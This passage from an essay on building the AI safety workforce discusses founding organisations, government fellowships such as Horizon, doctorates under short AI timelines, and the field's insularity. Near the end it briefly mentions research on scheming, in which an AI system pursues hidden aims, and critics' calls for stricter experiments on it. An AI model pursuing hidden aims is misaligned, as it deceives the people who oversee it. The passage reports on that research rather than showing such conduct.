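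Adding these results together would count some companies twice. Lucid Computing was in Seldon's first batch, and Kidd also lists it among the organisations that Halcyon helped to launch. Money raised is also a weak measure of how much a company improves safety, because investors fund companies they expect to be profitable.

Constellation offers four months of funding, operational support and access to its network, and plans a more ambitious version of its incubator. Kairos intends to open Kairos Labs in early 2027 for non-technical projects, which it thinks existing incubators neglect. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, incubators and funders want founders with credibility, which people usually gain through research, but research fellowships reject most people whose talents lie elsewhere. This may explain the neglect that Kairos describes.

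### The case against encouraging founders

The 2026 review also found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. Nobody seems to know how many AI safety organisations start each year or how many survive, and no incubator has said publicly that it struggles to find promising applicants. There may be plenty of potential founders but too little support for them, in which case seed money would help the field more than another course on founding.

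Beginners had trouble getting funding when Hobbhahn wrote. Ajeya Cotra, who then led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety, replied that funding new organisations often led to complications, particularly when founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to train or change career. Cotra was also the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants, so even a good proposal might have to wait.

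Another commenter preferred new teams inside existing organisations, because every independent organisation adds a place where dangerous information could leak or safety work could turn into capabilities research. But someone else had asked several organisations why they didn't hire more people, and concluded that growth is much harder than it looks, since large organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction. When Kairos announced its plan to reach 18 staff by the end of 2026, a commenter similarly warned it to be ready to fire people if it grew too fast.

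Habryka objects to what he expects the founders to build. In his exchange with Kidd, he predicted that young people encouraged to start something in AI safety will mostly end up making reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring) and selling them to the large AI companies, which use them to make their models more capable. He guessed that this does more harm than good, though he wasn't confident. He also pointed out that the most obvious examples of founders in AI safety are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind.

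Kidd knew of only two companies of this kind that had come out of AI safety, compared with the 150 or so organisations he counted that promote it. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years. Kidd's count also gives every organisation equal weight, although one company that noticeably speeds up a leading developer could outweigh dozens of small non-profits.

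Hobbhahn had argued that an organisation with less than about $50 million can't train models near the frontier, which made him less worried about harm. That argument doesn't address Habryka's concern, because a company can sell training tasks without training a model. Seldon lists drift away from safety-critical problems as one of the most likely ways its programme could fail. Its companies' contracts with xAI and Anthropic could be a sign of success or of that drift, depending on what the companies sell.

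### Who should start an organisation

Habryka does want more organisations, but he wants them to come from people who understand the problem well and have either shown this in public writing or spent a long time with a mentor who understands it. Kidd agrees that would-be founders should publish their plans for criticism, though he doesn't think they all need to do original research. Someone who discovered the field ten weeks ago would find it difficult to meet either standard.

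The programmes' own choices suggest the same thing. The founders' stream that McCormick helps run at MATS is a fellowship, but it looks for strong technical skills, expertise in AI safety, biosecurity or cybersecurity, and experience working on a usable product, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. Few people who have just finished a first course have all of these. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded something, but MATS admits some already experienced people, so that figure is a poor guide to what a typical beginner could do.

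Founding therefore suits people who have worked for some years, in AI safety or elsewhere, much better than it suits recent trainees. An experienced founder can supervise the people they hire, and a funder can look at what they have already run. One commenter on Hobbhahn's essay had led a machine-learning team, spent a year and a half on independent alignment research, and been turned down by many AI safety employers. He had ideas for a handful of staff and wanted to start an organisation. A funder looking for founders should look for people like him. (He found a job through the comment instead.)

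Recent trainees can still help start organisations without leading them. A new organisation needs someone to recruit staff, raise money and run events. A junior who does this for an experienced founder learns how an organisation works while someone else is responsible for mistakes. Handzel took his chief-of-staff job in the Generator Residency for that reason.

People who want to lead could start with a project they can finish, such as a conference. If it goes badly, they lose a venue deposit and a few months, whereas staff would also lose their jobs if an organisation went badly. Hobbhahn suggested that two to five people work together for half a year on independent funding, and disband amicably if they don't get on or can't find a good plan. A funder could give recent fellows such a grant on the condition that they meet an experienced adviser every week, then decide whether to give them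 a larger one after seeing what they did.

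## Sending trainees into government and universities

A trainee who can't get a job at an AI safety organisation, and isn't ready to start one, could work for an employer outside the field. Careers advisers have suggested this for years. In *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, a question-and-answer session that seems to date from 2023, someone complained that fellowships had between six and 31 times as many applicants as places. Hoskin agreed that the lack of mentors was frustrating, but said it was much less of a bottleneck for people who entered the field through academia, software engineering or governance. Hoskin added that 80,000 Hours already recommended the academic and engineering routes above fellowships.

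Universities, ministries and technology companies already have managers and pay them, so trainees who go there don't use up the AI safety field's supervision capacity. If enough trainees did this, programmes wouldn't have to cut their intake. But this only helps if those employers have room and the trainees either work on AI safety there or return to it later. An engineer at an ordinary software company usually does no safety work, though Hoskin thought such a person could donate part of their salary and move into safety work if more jobs opened. Government and universities are more promising because some of their staff already work on AI safety.

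### What government work requires

People who want to influence AI policy need to know which agencies exist, what each can legally do, and when a proposal has a chance. They also need to get on with people who disagree with them, accept partial wins, and explain technical questions in memos and meetings. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites some unpublished evidence suggesting that employers particularly want experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. The review found almost no public information about what governance organisations need, and its conclusions are less certain in this area than in any other.

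The employers and funders whom John Teichman interviewed for MATS described technically strong candidates who didn't know how Congress differs from the executive branch or how policy gets made. MATS Research concluded that people learn much of this only by working in or near government. A placement in a congressional office, an agency, a think tank or an industry body therefore teaches far more than a policy project done in isolation. Few of the interviews concerned governance, so this may reflect a handful of opinions. It is easy to believe, though, because someone working alone could spend three months designing a licence for AI developers without learning that the agency they had in mind has no power to issue one.

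Many governance fellowships still centre on a project. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a programme in which fellows carried out a research project under an expert's guidance from June to August. Being in Washington at least let them meet people who work on policy there.

People who want to work on American policy usually have to live in Washington, and those who work on European policy usually have to live in Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy. These requirements exclude many of the people whom remote courses reach, such as a student in Nairobi who can take BlueDot's course and do a SPAR project from home but can't take a job in the US Senate.

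*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowship programmes, which together produce graduates numbering in the mid-hundreds each year. At least a few of these programmes left places unfilled despite having plenty of applicants. Sending them more research trainees would therefore fill those places only if the trainees had the political and social skills that selectors didn't find in other applicants.

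### The Horizon Fellowship's record

The Horizon Fellowship places people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service reported in a January job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing another 35, its largest cohort yet. That cohort is equivalent to about 7% of the governance fellows who finish in a year, if there are 500 of them, and less than 2% of the research fellows.

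Horizon trains its fellows remotely for about ten weeks and then introduces them to possible hosts. Nearly all of them find one, and most get several offers, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon pays the salary, so the host gets a free member of staff, which makes the placement rate less impressive. A fellow with some experience earns $130,000 for the year. With the stipends for benefits, training and relocation, the total is up to $153,000, or about $2,900 a week, which is close to what MATS spends on a fellow's stipend and computing. But the host supervises all of the Horizon fellow's work, so the funder gets supervision that doesn't come from AI safety's few senior people.

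The jobs fellows take after Horizon stops paying them are better evidence. Over 90% of alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, including at the State Department and the Department of War. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an advertisement from 2025, put the figure at 100%, but it also counted people who went on to graduate programmes. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service.

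None of these figures measures the share who work on AI safety. Horizon also recruits biotechnology specialists, and one of the employers it names is a national commission on biotechnology. An alum who works on gene synthesis or semiconductor subsidies counts as a success for Horizon but doesn't add to the AI safety workforce. Some alumni would also probably have gone into policy without Horizon.

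Beginners get less from Horizon than its overall record suggests. People with under three years' experience and no doctorate can only go to think tanks, and for six months instead of 12. They can still contribute to policy work there, but they don't see how an agency or a congressional office works from the inside. Horizon has a faster programme that places people in federal offices, but fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) describes it as for experienced professionals.

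Placement is also slow. Applications for Horizon's 2027 cohort closed in August 2026, and most of those fellows will start work in the summer of 2027. If Horizon keeps to this schedule, someone who takes a first course this winter can't start before the summer of 2028.

Horizon says its biggest obstacle to growth is staff capacity. A funder who wanted more people in government could therefore do more by helping Horizon recruit programme staff than by training more people to apply. Horizon is also expanding its part-time Career Accelerator, which offers people at all career stages mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 each. The two pilot cohorts had just over 60 participants and about $400,000 in grants in total, and Horizon plans to take 100 to 150 people a year. The grants could help people like those in the complaint against 80,000 Hours, who had nobody to pay them while they changed careers.

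### Whether government jobs relieve the crowding

A fellowship-funded placement is an extra post, since the office would probably not have hired anyone otherwise. After it ends, the fellow competes for ordinary government jobs, where anyone they displace is probably from outside AI safety. Suppose Tom, who lost the AI safety job to Maya, becomes a congressional aide who covers technology. The person he beats is probably another aide, who finds a different job in politics. AI safety loses nobody and gains whatever Tom does differently from that aide when he works on an AI bill.

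How much Tom can do depends on how often that happens. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. In most offices, one aide handles AI along with several other subjects. If Tom spends a fifth of his time on AI, five people like him put in the same hours as one full-time specialist. But an hour spent on the wording of a law may matter more than a week spent on a research paper that few people read.

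Another programme, TechCongress, gives a clearer picture of the mixture because it publishes each fellow's subjects. It placed 15 technologists in Congress in 2026, and nine of them have AI in their portfolios, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. One of the nine covers AI and energy, including permits, transmission lines and data centres. Another works partly on using AI to help congressional staff with their research. These are reasonable jobs for technologists, and TechCongress never set out to staff the AI safety field, but only some of the nine are likely to spend much time on catastrophic risk.

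Jobs that deal only with AI would suit trainees better, and there may soon be more of them. The congressman in Irwin's article, a Texas Republican, is hiring a fellow to work only on AI, and Irwin expects other offices to follow. If one in five of the 435 House members did the same, they would create 87 jobs. Trainees would probably compete with one another for many of these, so some of the crowding would move to Washington.

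Committees employ most of the technical experts in Congress, and the majority party chooses most of them. Democrats take over the majority in January 2027 (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), so they will soon be selecting staff. This helps people who already know Democratic offices, but it is little use to someone who has just finished a fellowship in Berkeley. A change of majority also mostly replaces staff instead of adding to them. A permanent increase in technical staff would need something like Max Moran's proposal, in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), to rebuild the technical think tank that Congress lost in 1995.

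Paying for government staff with private money also has a political drawback. Coefficient Giving funded Horizon's first cohort. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, who considers it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon can answer that the host decides what fellows do, but the funder still affects which views an office hears. The objection would be harder to dismiss if the same funder paid for 350 fellows instead of 35. A legislator who came to distrust the programme might also distrust AI safety advice from others. Jobs on the government's own payroll avoid this problem, which is a reason to treat a privately funded placement as a short introduction to government work.

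### Supervision and money at universities

A doctoral student gets several years of income, a supervisor and a degree that employers outside AI safety recognise. *The career and the community* argued in 2019 that almost all the best mentoring for most skills was outside effective altruism, and that a future researcher should ideally do a doctorate with a professor who cares about supervising well. The degree also helps graduates get into government, because Horizon accepts it in place of the three years' experience needed for the longer placements and the ones inside government.

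Kidd thinks a computer science doctorate is among the best options for many rejected applicants, but he doesn't believe AI safety researchers need one. He did his own doctorate in physics from 2017 to 2023, and was helping to run MATS before he finished.

University places are also in demand. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says academia isn't short of students. Until recently, most academics saw people who worried about existential risk from AI as fringe, so Hoskin's advice may have been better in 2023 than it is now.

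Whether a doctorate relieves crowding in AI safety depends on whom the professor would otherwise have taken. A trainee who joins a well-known alignment group probably displaces another applicant who wanted to do the same research, as might happen at a non-profit. If the trainee instead joins a group that studies software testing and persuades its professor to let them test AI agents, the place would probably otherwise have gone to someone outside the field. The field then gains a researcher and a professor who knows something about the problem.

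Established professors matter much more here than trainees who might become professors. Suppose each professor supervises five doctoral students at a time, a doctorate takes five years, and one student in ten becomes a professor immediately afterwards. Under the earlier model, supervision capacity then grows by about 8% a year, compared with 32% for organisations whose juniors start to supervise after two years. But if 100 established professors each took one student in AI safety, the field would gain 100 supervised places in the first autumn. At three juniors per supervisor, AI safety organisations would need 33 more senior people to provide as many.

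A professor from outside the field can teach a student to design experiments and write up the results, but may not know which results would reduce the risk from AI. Students also need papers that reviewers will accept, which could push them towards the easier problems that Jeremy complained about at MATS. A researcher at a safety organisation could help by advising the student for an hour every two weeks, or 26 hours a year, which is far less time than managing an employee takes.

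Funding is a harder problem. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field depend on donors who worry about advanced AI. Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI, including universities. If these donors pay a doctoral student's stipend, it competes with fellowships and junior salaries for the same grants. If the university pays it in return for teaching, the donors save money but get less of the student's time. The average computer science stipend is also about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, so this route is difficult for the people with mortgages and children described in earlier sections.

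Academics have less computing power than companies, too. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university department can pay for. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that many researchers feel they must go into industry to work on the best models. The gap may be smaller than they think, because some company employees report having little more access than academics. But academics can choose their own questions and publish the answers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers was mostly about how the papers would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

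### A doctorate that starts in 2027

Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in September 2027 finishes in 2032. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder is mid-2028, during that student's first year. If the degree were useful only once completed, it would be a very poor choice for anyone who shares his view.

Doctoral students do research during their degrees, however. Suppose a student spends the first year mainly on courses and then does safety research at half the pace of a full-time employee. Another trainee does a fellowship in the summer of 2027 and looks for a job that starts in January 2028, but does no safety work if the search fails. The table shows how much useful work each could do before AI makes human research unnecessary.

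| Human research stops mattering after | Doctoral student | Trainee who gets a job | Chance of a job that makes the two equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | None | 6 months | 0% |
| June 2030 | 11 months | 30 months | 37% |
| August 2032 | 24 months | 56 months | 43% |

On the shortest timeline, any chance of a job is better than the doctorate. On the other two timelines, the choice depends mostly on how likely the trainee is to get a job. About 80% of past fellows in Clay's data stayed in AI safety, and someone with a chance like that should look for a job. Someone rejected by six fellowships may have a 10% chance, and would contribute more as a doctoral student if a university admits them.

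The assumption about pace matters more than the choice between 2030 and 2032. A student who did safety research full-time after the first year would do as much as a job seeker with a 73% or 86% chance of getting a job. A student who planned to switch to safety only after a doctorate on an unrelated subject would do nothing useful before 2032. The supervisor and topic therefore matter more than the university's reputation, at least for people with short timelines.

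A doctoral student can also leave early. If a safety organisation offers a good job in late 2029, the student can take it, having earned an income and done about a year of research. Starting a doctorate is therefore less risky than its end date suggests, though a student who leaves gives up the credential.

### The criticism that the field is too insular

AI safety researchers mostly train in the field's own programmes, get their funding from a few linked donors, and publish on their own websites. Many also live with or date one another. Transformer argues that this lets them work quickly but also means their ideas get too little outside scrutiny, so much of the research focuses on a few fashionable subjects.

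The article has some evidence for this. Researchers who study natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, a popular branch of interpretability, ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. A group of critics compared research on scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims, to the ape-language studies of about 50 years ago, in which researchers who hoped to find language saw more of it than was there. The critics want stricter experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

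A student in a language-processing group would learn the older methods and have to persuade people who don't already agree. But universities follow fashions too. Saphra and a co-author wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some academics into mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Sending many trainees into the same few departments could reproduce the field's habits on campus.

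Peer review is also slower and less careful than its reputation suggests. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI, and overworked reviewers increasingly leave the work to ChatGPT. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

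That attitude makes it risky for trainees to leave the circle. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". A student who spends five years in a department with no other safety researchers could come back a better scientist and still be unknown to employers in the field. Joint projects with people in the field would reduce this risk. It would also help if employers read applicants' published papers to judge their quality.
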